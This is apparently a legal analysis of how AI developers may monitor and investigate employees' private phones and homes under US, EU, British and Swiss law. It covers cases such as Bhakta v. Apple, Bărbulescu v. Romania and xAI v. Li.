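New York exempts systems from its notice requirement if they manage email or internet traffic in general, without targeting anyone, to maintain or protect a computer system. A spam filter on the company's mail server would normally qualify. The penalties for failing to give notice are too small to worry a large developer, but without a notice the developer would find it harder to argue later that staff knew about the monitoring.

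### Talking about working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors and independent contractors. Engineers covered by the Act may discuss home monitoring with one another and complain about it jointly, and they may usually take the complaint to a journalist. An employer may not spy on such activity or give the impression that it does.

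This limits how a developer can word its secrecy rules. A developer can forbid staff to reveal a training recipe, but a rule against revealing "anything about the company" could stop them from talking about their hours or the software on their phones.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, set its current test for workplace rules in *Stericycle* (2023). The Board's lawyers must first show that a rule could reasonably discourage an employee who depends on her job from using her rights under the act. The employer must then show that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule could not serve.

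The test may not last. *Labor Law Today* (2026), a review published in February by the law firm Perkins Coie, included *Stericycle* in its outlook for changes at the Board. By tradition, the Board needs three votes to overturn its own decisions. At the start of 2026 it had three members, two of them appointed by President Trump. The term of the third, David Prouty, ran until August, and the Board can't decide cases with fewer than three members. The Board's prosecutors have already become more lenient. In 2022 their head issued a memo urging the Board to restrict intrusive monitoring, but her successor withdrew it in February 2025.

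Several cases against Apple show the current position of the NLRB and its prosecutors. In April 2025, Apple settled a former employee's case by agreeing not to enforce its definition of "proprietary information" anywhere in the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Clarify Confidentiality Pacts in Labor Board Deal* (2025). The employee had filed her charge in October 2021, according to the NLRB's case record. In the NLRB notice to staff, Apple promised not to treat "anything not explicitly, publicly, or purposefully disclosed by Apple" as confidential.

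That autumn, prosecutors in a separate case withdrew allegations that Apple had put workers under surveillance or made them think it had (Insurance Journal, 2025). In May 2026 the Board ruled that Apple had lawfully dismissed Ellen Shen, a developer who had sent mass emails and Slack messages about her personal issues with management (Bloomberg Government, *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer's Labor Law Charges*, 2026). An engineer who objects to monitoring is therefore safer if she raises it as a problem she shares with colleagues.

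### California's privacy act

The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of larger businesses since January 2023. An engineer can ask her employer what personal information it holds about her, have mistakes corrected, and request deletion, though the employer may keep data it needs for purposes such as security or meeting legal duties. She can also limit some uses of sensitive information, including her precise location and the contents of private messages. Any information the employer collects must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collecting it.

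The act protects California residents in general, so an engineer's husband or lodger also has rights under it if a developer's software collects data about them. Residents can sue under the act only after certain data breaches, and regulators enforce its other provisions.

New rules under the act took effect on 1 January 2026. A business must now write a risk assessment before it starts certain kinds of processing, including the use of automated systems that systematically observe employees and infer things such as their reliability or behaviour. It must weigh the benefits against the harm to privacy and describe its safeguards. It has until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026 and still continues.

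Behaviour analytics could well fall under this rule, particularly if it tracks people's movements. A developer would then have to explain in writing why it needs each kind of data, which would be easier for downloads from a code repository than for late-night internet use at home.

From 1 January 2027, a second set of rules covers technology that wholly or largely replaces human judgement in decisions on hiring, pay, promotion, suspension and dismissal. Employers must tell people about the technology beforehand, explain on request how it reached a decision, and generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. The rules would apply to monitoring software that automatically suspended everyone it flagged, but probably not if an investigator who understood the software's weaknesses examined each case and could clear the employee.

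California's legislature tried to go further in 2025 by passing SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and barred them from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools and pointing to the new privacy rules. Another bill, AB 1331, would have restricted surveillance in places such as break rooms, but it stalled in the state Senate.

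In July 2026, *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses' Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026) described state legislatures as "scrambling" to respond. In California, SB 7's sponsor had introduced a successor, SB 947, and Newsom had until 30 September to act on that year's bills. Maine's legislature had passed LD 61, which dealt directly with monitoring in employees' homes and on their own devices. A developer with staff in either state should check what became of these bills before it settles its policy.

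### Bhakta v. Apple

Amar Bhakta joined Apple in 2020 to manage digital-advertising technology, and sued the company in December 2024 while still working there. In his complaint, *Amar Bhakta v. Apple, Inc* (2024), he accuses Apple of making staff give up their privacy as a condition of employment and of restricting what they say about their work. He sued under a California law that lets an employee seek penalties on the state's behalf, so the case also concerns Apple's other Californian staff, who number more than 36,000.

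Bhakta says Apple requires staff to work on Apple devices and be reachable off duty, and lets them either carry an iPhone that Apple owns, with limits on private use, or use their own. He says he used his own, which became "Apple-managed" when Apple installed a digital SIM card and a program that routes traffic through Apple's network.

Apple's work tools also need an account with iCloud, the company's online storage service. Since each device can have only one primary iCloud account, Bhakta had to use his private one for work. Such an account may hold family photographs, health data, passwords and backups of other devices.

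The complaint quotes a policy under which Apple can access everything stored on such a phone, or on any device it owns, during a security search. Another policy requires Apple to know where every such device is. Bhakta says a third suggests that Apple may search employees' home offices. He also says that Apple refused to let him speak publicly about digital advertising and made him remove details of his job from his LinkedIn profile.

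Apple disputes the claims. A spokesperson said that every employee has the right to discuss wages, hours and working conditions, and that Apple trains staff on this every year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *A current Apple employee is suing the company*). Two of the documents Bhakta cites also help Apple. In one, Apple says it will not access private data in personal iCloud accounts except as certain other agreements allow. The other, a footnote in his employment agreement, preserves the right to speak freely about pay and conditions. Bhakta calls the first statement deceptive because the other agreements are so broad, and considers the footnote too narrow because it mentions only speaking, and only about one's own pay and conditions.

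The complaint mostly describes what Apple's policies would let the company do, and gives no example of someone at Apple opening Bhakta's photographs or messages. He may not need one, since he argues that the conditions themselves are unlawful, but its absence makes the intrusion harder to judge. *Cochran* supports his claim for expenses if Apple in practice required him to use his own phone and account, though Apple can answer that it offered him a phone. His argument that Apple controls employees' lives outside work relies partly on sections 96(k) and 98.6, which courts have read narrowly.

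Apple may find it harder to justify needing so much access because its own User Enrollment feature lets other employers manage work apps on private iPhones without it. If Apple could protect its secrets the same way, Bhakta has a good example of a less intrusive option.

In May 2025 the judge put off deciding whether to send the case to an early evaluation conference, a new procedure meant to resolve such lawsuits quickly (Daily Journal's *'New-fangled' resolution considered in Apple PAGA lawsuit* (2025)). No court had by then ruled on whether the allegations were true.

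### xAI and the tracking software

In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had told its "tutors", who help train its Grok models, to install a time-tracking program called Hubstaff. Tutors without a company computer were told to install it on their personal computers. Hubstaff can take screenshots and record which websites and apps a person uses and how active the keyboard and mouse are.

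xAI told staff that it wanted a clearer view of the tutors' daily work and better use of its resources, and that the tracking would apply during working hours. Some tutors objected to having an employer's tracking program on a machine that also held their private lives, and at least one said they would resign over it. After the newspaper asked xAI about the instruction, the company told tutors who had requested a company laptop that they could wait for it before installing Hubstaff.

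xAI had a fair argument that an employer which pays people for hours at home may check that they worked them. Hubstaff runs while its user is on the clock, so it needn't record anyone's evening. But a screenshot at 11 in the morning can still catch a message from a doctor, and on a shared computer it may catch a partner's open documents. A Californian tutor could also have argued that xAI had a less intrusive option, as it showed by offering the laptops. For security the laptop was better anyway. Hubstaff would tell xAI how a tutor spent the morning, but it wouldn't keep malware on the tutor's computer away from xAI's data.

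No court is publicly known to have ruled on the instruction. xAI laid off about 500 of its tutors in September 2025 and now belongs to SpaceX. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told SpaceX staff in August 2026 that Grok would train on the "sum total" of the company's information, including their own work. SpaceX has not said publicly which employee data this includes. If it includes messages or recordings from private devices, data collected by monitoring staff would also be used to train Grok.

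Employees may resist monitoring even on company computers. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its American employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots as training data for AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Meta said it had safeguards and would not use the data in performance reviews. Hong reports that about 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme. Meta's legal position is still stronger than xAI's was, because Meta owns the computers.

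### Four measures, from safest to riskiest

The ratings below assume a private employer with staff in California and New York. Employers in other states usually have more freedom, though federal labour law still applies.

| Measure | Legal risk | Main reasons | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional router | Low | Nobody has to accept it, and the employer receives no data | Give it away, and keep no list of who declined |
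| Ban on certain apps | Low on work devices, medium to high on private phones | On private phones it can restrict politics, recreation or organising | Ban the apps from the work profile, or ban work secrets from the apps |
| Compulsory MDM on a private phone | Medium with a work profile, high with control of the whole phone | The employer may owe part of the bill, and wide access invites privacy claims | Offer a company phone |
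| Required home inspection | High | It exposes the household and facts the employer is better off not knowing | Offer a desk at the office for sensitive work |

The router becomes riskier if the employer makes it compulsory or manages it remotely. California law then requires the employer to pay for it, and any record of the household's traffic raises the interception problem.

An employer's legal position on mobile device management (MDM) depends largely on whether employees can realistically refuse it. An employer that offers a company phone can argue that the employee chose to use her own. That argument is weaker if she would have to wait three months for the company phone or lose part of an allowance. If the employer has full control of her phone and wipes it, the policy she signed may not cover her relatives' losses.

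Employers have few legal arguments for inspecting employees' homes. They can't claim that federal safety rules require it, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has said since 2000 that it doesn't expect employers to inspect home offices. An inspector might see medication, a religious object or a union leaflet, and if the company later dismissed the employee, she could argue that one of these was the real reason. An inspection would also affect any flatmates who hadn't agreed to it, and the employer would have to pay hourly employees for the time.

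Inspecting an employee's home by camera may still violate privacy rights. In 2022 a federal judge in Ohio ruled that Cleveland State University had violated a student's constitutional rights by making him show his bedroom to a webcam before a chemistry test. That ruling concerned a public university, but California's constitutional right to privacy also applies to private employers.

A New Jersey lawsuit may test whether a private employer can use webcams to monitor employees at home. According to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026), Glennis Von Sander-Timinski alleges that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions dismissed her after she objected to software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day, or once every three minutes of an eight-hour day. Her doctor had linked the monitoring to anxiety and lupus flare-ups, so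 an employer in such a case may also face claims under disability law.

A rule against sending training methods, code or unreleased results through Signal protects the same secrets as a ban on installing the app, but still lets engineers use Signal to talk to their families or organise a complaint about monitoring.

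## What do European, Swiss and British rules allow?

A European employer may check a few security facts about a private phone that its staff use for work, such as whether the software is up to date. It may rarely look at anything personal on the phone, and an employee's signed consent rarely changes that. American law mostly prohibits specific practices, whereas in the EU and Britain an employer needs a legal reason for each kind of personal information before collecting it. Swiss employment law has much the same effect.

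### The test an employer has to pass

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed personal information in the EU since 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving. Suppose an AI developer wants to stop employees' private phones from opening work email if their software is outdated.

Under the GDPR, the developer needs one of six legal bases for using personal data. An employer can use bank details because the employment contract obliges it to pay staff, and tax records because the law requires them. Neither the law nor the EU's voluntary AI code of practice specifically obliges a developer to inspect private phones, so security checks usually rely on the employer's "legitimate interests". The Article 29 Working Party, the forum of EU data-protection regulators until 2018, explained this basis in a June 2017 opinion on monitoring at work. The employer must have a legitimate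 purpose and use a necessary and proportionate method in the least intrusive way. Employees have a right to object.

"Necessary" is stricter than "useful". To block outdated phones, the developer needs to know each phone's operating system version. It doesn't need a list of installed apps, even if that list might reveal something useful. If it gives everyone a work phone and keeps work email off private ones, it may not need to check private phones at all.

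A necessary check can still be too intrusive for the risk. Checking a phone's operating system version when an employee opens her email is a small intrusion, but tracking the phone all weekend in case she loses it is a large one. The Article 29 Working Party suggests limiting where and when employers monitor and what types of data they collect. For example, a tracking system can record a phone's location but show it to the employer only after someone reports the phone lost.

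Employers must tell staff about the check in advance, including what it collects and why. If the check is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the employer must first write a data protection impact assessment that describes the processing, the risks and the safeguards. If the employer can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before going ahead.

An employer needs a further, narrower justification to use information about health, religion, union membership or sex life. A list of apps could fall under this rule, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if it reveals such facts only indirectly.

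### Why consent rarely works

Under the GDPR, people must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without suffering for it. An engineer whose employer asks to install software on her phone may worry that refusing will hurt her chances of promotion, even if the consent form says she has a choice. The Article 29 Working Party concluded that employees can consent freely only in exceptional circumstances, when their answer has no consequences. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in 2018, took the same view in its 2020 guidelines. Failing to change a default setting doesn't count as consent.

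German law is slightly more permissive. An employee's consent may count as freely given if she gains an advantage or wants the same thing as her employer. A free security key for her private email would meet this condition, as long as nobody records who turned it down.

Gifts to staff can still raise legal problems if they send data back to the employer. The Article 29 Working Party says that when an employer gives staff fitness trackers, only the employee should see her health data. The employer may not receive even group totals through an outside company, because it could often identify individuals, even among more than a thousand staff. A quarterly total of blocked website lookups, split by type of site, could come close to health data, though the lookups themselves are not. A European employer that pays for a home filter would do best to receive no statistics from it.

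As in America, an employee can't consent for the rest of her household, whose members have their own rights under the GDPR. The law exempts a family's use of its own data at home, but the exemption doesn't extend to an employer that receives those data. In another of the Working Party's examples, a haulage company films its drivers and also records pedestrians. The company's interest in better driving doesn't justify filming either group.

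### Reading anything on someone's device

A separate EU rule, in the ePrivacy Directive, protects the device itself. Nobody may store information on a person's phone or computer, or read information already there, without the user's consent. Consent is not required if the storage or access is needed solely to transmit a communication, or is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. Most people know the rule from cookie banners, but it also covers security apps and applies whether or not the information is personal.

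Employers therefore need consent that their staff usually can't give freely. In 2017 the Working Party asked legislators to create an exception for devices that employers issue, but the Commission abandoned the planned ePrivacy Regulation in 2025, so the exception never became law. An employer can argue that an engineer who wants work email on her own phone has requested a service, and that a short security check is strictly necessary to provide it safely. That argument is reasonable for checking the phone's system version, but it could not plausibly justify collecting her browsing history.

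In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would move the rule for personal data on people's devices into a new Article 88a of the GDPR. The Commission's text added an exception for keeping a requested service, or the device used for it, secure. That would make a device posture check easier to justify, but only if the employee had requested the service.

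The proposal is not yet law. The member states' June 2026 draft kept Article 88a, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament still had no position four days later, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the Parliament's camps as far apart earlier that month.

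Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) summarises a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which concludes that the Commission's proposal under negotiation would weaken employees' data-protection rights. Uber drivers have defended their rights at work by using the right to see their own data, and an engineer could use the same right to find out what a security app had sent.

Britain has kept the device rule too. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds examples of what can be strictly necessary for a requested service, including confirming a user's identity and making sure the service doesn't weaken the device's security. The act also raises the maximum fine for breaking the rule from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

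### Two dismissals that reached Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, Switzerland and every EU country. Article 8 protects private life, the home and correspondence. The Convention binds states, so an employee can't sue a private company in that court, but she can complain that her country's courts failed to protect her from the company.

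Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in Bucharest. His employer asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions, and banned staff from using company equipment for personal purposes. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for just over a week, then asked him to explain his private use of the internet. He replied that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes later the company showed him 45 pages of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. Five of the messages came from his personal Messenger account. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

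In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated Article 8. The court accepted that a company may check whether its staff are working, but wrote that its instructions cannot "reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The judgment lists six factors for national courts to weigh.

| Factor | What went wrong in Bărbulescu's case |
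|---|---|
| Clear notice before monitoring starts | He knew about the ban on private use, but apparently not that the company might read his messages |
| How much the employer monitors, for how long, and who sees the results | The company recorded all his messages in real time and printed them, and the Romanian courts did not examine how intrusive this was |
| A legitimate reason, and a weightier one for reading content | One court mentioned risks such as leaked trade secrets, but nobody suggested he had caused any |
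| Whether a less intrusive method would have worked | The Romanian courts did not examine this sufficiently |
| The consequences for the employee, and how the employer used the results | He lost his job, and the courts did not consider how serious that was |
| Safeguards, especially against reading content without warning | The courts never established when the company first read the messages |

The third row matters most to an AI developer. Every developer can say that it has secrets to lose, but that general worry did not justify reading Bărbulescu's messages. Although Bărbulescu won, he received none of the €200,000 he had sought for the harm he suffered, only €1,365 for legal costs.

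Eric Libert, deputy head of a regional surveillance unit at the French state railway, SNCF, lost his case after SNCF dismissed him over files on his work computer. While he was suspended over an unrelated accusation, his replacement found suspicious documents on the computer. SNCF then analysed the hard disk and found 1,562 pornographic files and several forged certificates, one of which had shortened the notice period on a flat.

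French courts presume that files on a work computer are professional unless the employee has marked them as personal. If he has, the employer may normally open them only with him present or after calling him in. In *Libert v. France* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. Libert, an SNCF employee, had named a whole drive "personal data" and kept pornographic images in a folder named "fun", but SNCF's rules told staff to use the word "private". According to the BBC's *Porn on computer*, the judges agreed that he had not properly identified the files as private.

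Both men were using company systems, but France's highest civil court has also ruled on private devices. In 2012 it ruled that an employer could not listen to recordings on an employee's own dictaphone in her absence. A year later it allowed an employer to open files not marked as personal on an employee's private USB stick, because she had plugged it into her work computer. Staff can avoid the second result by not connecting private devices to work computers.

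### What regulators say about homes and private phones

Employers sometimes monitor home workers with software that logs keystrokes, captures the screen or switches on the webcam. The Article 29 Working Party calls this disproportionate and thinks employers are very unlikely to have a legal basis for it. It prefers prevention to detection, so an employer that can block a harmful site should do that instead of recording every site people visit. The same reasoning supports filtering home workers' web access without keeping a log.

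On private devices, it says that a malware scan may reach everything on a phone, and that employers should in principle keep out of areas such as the photo folder. Sending all of a private phone's traffic through the company's network also risks showing the company what the owner browses in the evening. If an employer can't avoid monitoring private use of a work device, it should consider banning that use.

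The opinion was issued before the GDPR took effect, but national regulators still give similar advice. CNIL's *Sécurité des données personnelles* (2024), a security guide that the French regulator updated in 2026, recommends MDM software even for private phones used at work, because it lets the company set a common level of security. But it warns employers not to use MDM to hinder private use, for example by forbidding the owner to install apps, and not to open anything private in the phone's personal space. It also advises separating the phone's work area from the rest. An American employer that banned certain apps on a private phone would therefore go against French guidance.

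Hogan Lovells' *CNIL Releases BYOD Guidelines* describes older guidance that French employers must provide the equipment people need for their jobs, so private devices can only be an alternative to it. An employer may remotely erase work data but may not reserve the right to erase the whole phone. Keystroke loggers are unlawful unless an exceptional security need justifies them, according to CNIL's *Les outils informatiques au travail*. An AI developer might claim such a need for a few machines that hold model weights, but could hardly do so for a family computer.

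Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives the most detailed advice on monitoring people who work at home. Its *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* says that workers expect more privacy at home and that monitoring there can easily capture their families. Employers should address this risk in an impact assessment. They must use a less intrusive method if one would do, and they are particularly unlikely to be able to justify webcam pictures. When people work on their own devices, employers should make sure that monitoring doesn't capture private use.

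The ICO also recommends looking at traffic records before reading content. In its example, a recruitment agency suspects that staff are passing secrets to a competitor. The agency uses itemised call records to narrow down the suspects before monitoring anyone more closely. A ban on private use doesn't entitle an employer to read private messages. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of the 2025 act, so the details may change.

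In a survey that the ICO (2023) commissioned, 70% of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive, and 19% believed an employer had monitored them.

### What enforcement has cost

In December 2024 the CNIL fined a property company €40,000 over software that monitored staff, including those working from home. The program counted anyone who didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of three to 15 minutes as inactive, and the company could deduct that time from pay. It also took regular screenshots. The CNIL objected that people do plenty of work away from a keyboard, and that screenshots could capture private emails and passwords. The company had told staff about the software only orally and had written no impact assessment. Several people shared one administrator account, so the company couldn't tell who had looked at the screenshots.

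In 2025 Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined the motorway operator Autostrade per l'Italia €420,000 for using an employee's Facebook posts and private Messenger and WhatsApp chats in disciplinary proceedings. People who could see the messages had passed them to the company, but the Garante held that it should not have used them once it realised they were private. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake if it received a screenshot of an employee's private chat.

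A year earlier, the Garante had fined Selectra €80,000. The company had used backup software to copy a sales agent's work mailbox while he still worked with it, kept the copies for years and later used them in a lawsuit. In 2025 the Garante fined the region of Lombardy €50,000, partly for keeping records of its staff's internet use for a year.

In 2020 Hamburg's regulator imposed the largest of these penalties, fining the clothing company H&M €35.3 million for keeping notes on employees' private lives. Managers at its Nuremberg service centre had recorded illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, some of them picked up in casual conversation. Up to 50 managers could read the files. The regulator learned of the files after a configuration error briefly made them visible to the whole company. An insider-risk team that kept a file on employees' debts and relationships would be collecting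 similar material.

GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most penalties for monitoring staff are far smaller, and a large AI developer could pay them easily. An order to stop the monitoring can harm a company more than a fine. In February 2024 Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record attendance. The order covered more than 2,000 people at 38 sites.

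### Germany's works councils and the keylogger ruling

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them at their workplace. Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors staff behaviour or performance. The act refers to devices "intended" for monitoring, but courts apply it to any technology capable of monitoring. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court confirmed that even an attendance list in Excel can be covered.

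If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides, so the veto isn't absolute. The board can take months, which gives an employer good reason to offer the council something it can accept. Without a council there is no veto, and a new office may not have elected one.

The council's power depends on whether the employer can access the data. In January 2024 Hamburg's labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The company couldn't see what staff typed, so it couldn't use the accounts to monitor them. By the same logic, a free home filter that sends the employer no data probably needs no agreement.

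A works council can't waive employees' data protection rights. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that agreements between employers and works councils must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity, and that courts can fully review whether they do. The case began when a German company loaded more employee data into a new personnel system than its works council agreement allowed, and the employee who complained eventually received €200.

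Germany's best-known ruling on monitoring software concerned a web developer. In 2015 his employer told staff that it would log their internet traffic and asked anyone who disagreed to come forward. It then installed software on his work computer that logged his keystrokes and took screenshots. He admitted to working on a computer game and on jobs for his father's business, mostly in his breaks, and the company dismissed him.

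In July 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a company could not use data from a keystroke logger against an employee it had dismissed. The company had no concrete facts pointing to a crime or another serious breach when it installed the program, and the employee's silence was not consent. Without the data, the dismissal was invalid, because the company should first have warned him about the private work he had admitted to. The logger was on the employer's own computer in its own office, so a German court seems very unlikely to accept one on a home computer as a general precaution.

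### Switzerland's ban on watching behaviour

Switzerland isn't in the EU and doesn't apply the GDPR to purely Swiss employment. Its clearest rule is a health-and-safety provision, Article 26 of Ordinance 3 to the Labour Act, which forbids systems meant to watch employees' behaviour at work. An employer may use a monitoring system for other reasons, such as security, but must design it so that it doesn't harm employees' health or freedom of movement.

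Logging the websites a phone's owner visits monitors her behaviour, while checking whether the phone is encrypted examines only the device, even if the employer files both under "security". Courts also ask whether the employer had a less intrusive option. In a case decided by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court in 2013, a civil-defence organisation in Ticino had secretly run spyware on an employee's work computer for about three months because it suspected private use. The court held that this was unlawful and disproportionate, and that the employer could have blocked unwanted sites or analysed its own logs instead.

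Article 328b of the Swiss Code of Obligations also limits employers to using data that concern an employee's suitability for the job or are necessary to carry out the contract. Fines under Swiss data-protection law, up to 250,000 francs, generally fall on the responsible individual and only for intentional breaches of certain duties. A security chief who deliberately gave staff false information about an app could therefore be fined personally.

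### One app in London, Munich and Zurich

Suppose a Californian developer has offices in all three cities. Many of its staff read work email and chat messages on their own phones, and the security team wants the same protective app on all of those phones.

The standard version of the app checks each phone's operating system version, encryption and screen lock. It also lists every installed app, records the phone's location every 15 minutes, sends the name of each website visited to a dashboard that keeps it for 90 days, and lets the company erase the whole phone. The developer plans to make the app compulsory.

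The reduced version of the app runs in a work profile or its iPhone equivalent. When someone opens work email, the app checks the system version, encryption and screen lock, and reports only whether the phone passed. The company keeps only the latest result. Within work apps, the app blocks known malicious sites using a list stored on the phone, and it doesn't report the blocks. The company can erase only work data. Anyone who doesn't want the app gets a company phone immediately, without being asked why.

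| Step | London | Munich | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for collecting data | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests | A link to the job or the contract |
| Rule on reading a private phone | Consent, unless strictly necessary for a requested service | The same | Tell the user what happens and why, and that she can refuse |
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes | If the risk is high |
| Staff's role | The employer should consider consulting them | The works council must agree, or the conciliation board decides | Consultation, without a veto |
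| Standard version | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reduced version | Should pass | Should pass once the council agrees | Should pass |

In London, the developer starts with an impact assessment. The list of apps, the website names and the weekend locations all capture private use, which the ICO tells employers to avoid, and the log would also record a partner's use of the phone. The standard version also fails the device rule, because nobody needs a record of an employee's browsing to deliver her email. The developer can argue that the reduced version's three checks are strictly necessary for a service she asked for. If a court disagreed, her consent would be more convincing than an employee's usually is, because she could refuse without being penalised.

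In Munich, the same arguments rule out the standard version, even if the works council agrees to it. The council also has a say in the reduced version, because a record that a named employee's phone failed the check could show that she neglects updates. Before buying anything, the developer should give the council a written draft that lists the three checks, names the people who can see the results, sets the deletion period and rules out using the results in performance reviews. The draft should also cover later software updates, since a vendor could add a location feature.

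In Zurich, the website log and the location record conflict with the ban on monitoring employees' behaviour. Article 45c of the Telecommunications Act covers reading data on other people's devices over a network. It doesn't require prior consent, but users must know what happens to their data and that they can refuse. Refusing is practical because employees can use the company phone instead. The developer should consult staff before introducing the app, but it can go ahead if they object.

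Employers in two of the three cities would find it hard to avoid providing a company phone anyway. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2021 that a delivery company had to give its riders the bicycles and smartphones they needed for work, unless it paid them properly for using their own. Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, employers must also provide equipment unless they and their employees agree otherwise.

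The developer still has to decide where the results go. Sending them to a dashboard in San Francisco transfers personal data out of Europe, and all three legal systems require safeguards for such transfers. The company can join the transatlantic data-privacy frameworks, if its certification covers employee data, or use standard contractual clauses. It could also keep the results on a European server and have the mail system there block any phone that fails the check, so that nobody in California needs a list of employees with outdated phones.

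## What may a developer do when it suspects an employee?

A developer may search its own records as soon as it has a reason to suspect an employee. To examine her private phone, it needs her consent or the help of a court or the police. A specific suspicion makes that help easier to get, but it doesn't let the company enter her accounts on its own. Some AI developers also run the chatbot or email service that the suspect and her family use at home, which gives them an option few other employers have.

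| Route | What it requires | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the company's own systems | A policy that staff know about and, in Europe, a legal basis and a proportionate search | Work accounts, work devices, server logs |
| Voluntary handover | Consent that the employee could realistically refuse | Whatever she agrees to, but not other people's accounts |
| Preservation demand | A dispute that may well end in court | Nothing yet, but she must keep the evidence |
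| Early civil court order | Evidence of a likely win and of harm that money can't repair | The devices and accounts the judge names |
| Seizure under the US trade-secrets act | Proof that she would evade an ordinary order, among other conditions | Property that officers can find and take |
| Referral to the police | Nothing for the report itself, but police need probable cause for a search warrant | The places, devices and accounts in the warrant |

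### Starting with the company's own records

To be useful, a suspicion should be about a specific act, such as an account copying a whole code repository to an outside address at 2:10 a.m. Investigators should save the relevant logs before their scheduled deletion, and check file names, times and destinations before opening anyone's messages. Most automatic flags involve innocent people, so investigators should also look for an innocent explanation, such as a backup job.

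In Germany, an employer may use an employee's data to investigate a suspected crime only if documented facts support the suspicion. Elsewhere in Europe, the factors in the *Bărbulescu* judgment lead to much the same practice.

The company can suspend the employee's access and take back its laptop without proving wrongdoing, and it can reverse both steps if she turns out to be innocent. If the laptop is still logged in to her private email, investigators should leave that account alone, as the New York gym should have done.

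### Asking for the phone

In California, an investigator may ask an engineer for relevant private messages, but not for the passwords to her accounts. A fair agreement to examine her phone would name the device, the files the company is looking for and the period in question. An outside examiner could compare digital fingerprints of the missing files with the files on the phone and report only the matches. If the company wants to examine a family computer instead, the other adults who use it need to agree too.

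An employee who signs because the developer threatened to call the FBI hasn't consented freely, which can invalidate the consent. California's professional rules also forbid lawyers to threaten criminal charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute.

If she refuses, the company can send a preservation demand, a letter telling her to keep the devices, files and messages that may matter in a lawsuit. American law already requires people to keep such evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. The letter makes it hard for her to claim later that she didn't know she had to keep it.

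A company that destroys evidence can lose its case as a result. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses *WeRide v. Huang*, in which a self-driving car company accused two former executives of involvement in copying its source code and founding a rival, AllRide. In 2020 the judge ruled against AllRide without a trial because it had kept deleting old emails automatically, wiped laptops and switched to a messaging service with disappearing messages.

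But a preservation letter also alerts a thief to the investigation. An employer that expects her to wipe her phone in response may prefer to go to court before sending one.

### xAI v. Li

xAI tried most of the civil routes against its former engineer Xuechen Li within about three weeks. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* relays the company's account. On 11 August 2025, a routine review of security logs showed that Li had taken confidential data, and xAI demanded that he return and destroy it. Li hired a criminal defence lawyer and, according to xAI, confessed in meetings on 14 and 15 August and in a handwritten note.

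On 18 August he handed over devices and authorised xAI to search them. But xAI says he had changed the password to an important account a week earlier, and that it later found accounts he hadn't disclosed. A voluntary search relies on the suspect to say where to look, as did the statement Linwei Ding signed for Google.

xAI (2025) then sued Li under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. On 2 September Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue early in a case to prevent harm before anyone has proved the accusations. The company normally has to show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the order is fair to both sides and that it serves the public interest.

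Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Li had three business days to do the following:

- give up his personal devices and online storage, including Gmail, Google Drive and iCloud, for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information
- supply the passwords and login codes, and help xAI to reset any he had forgotten
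- return papers and notebooks containing xAI's information
- list in writing every place, device and account where he had kept or opened that information

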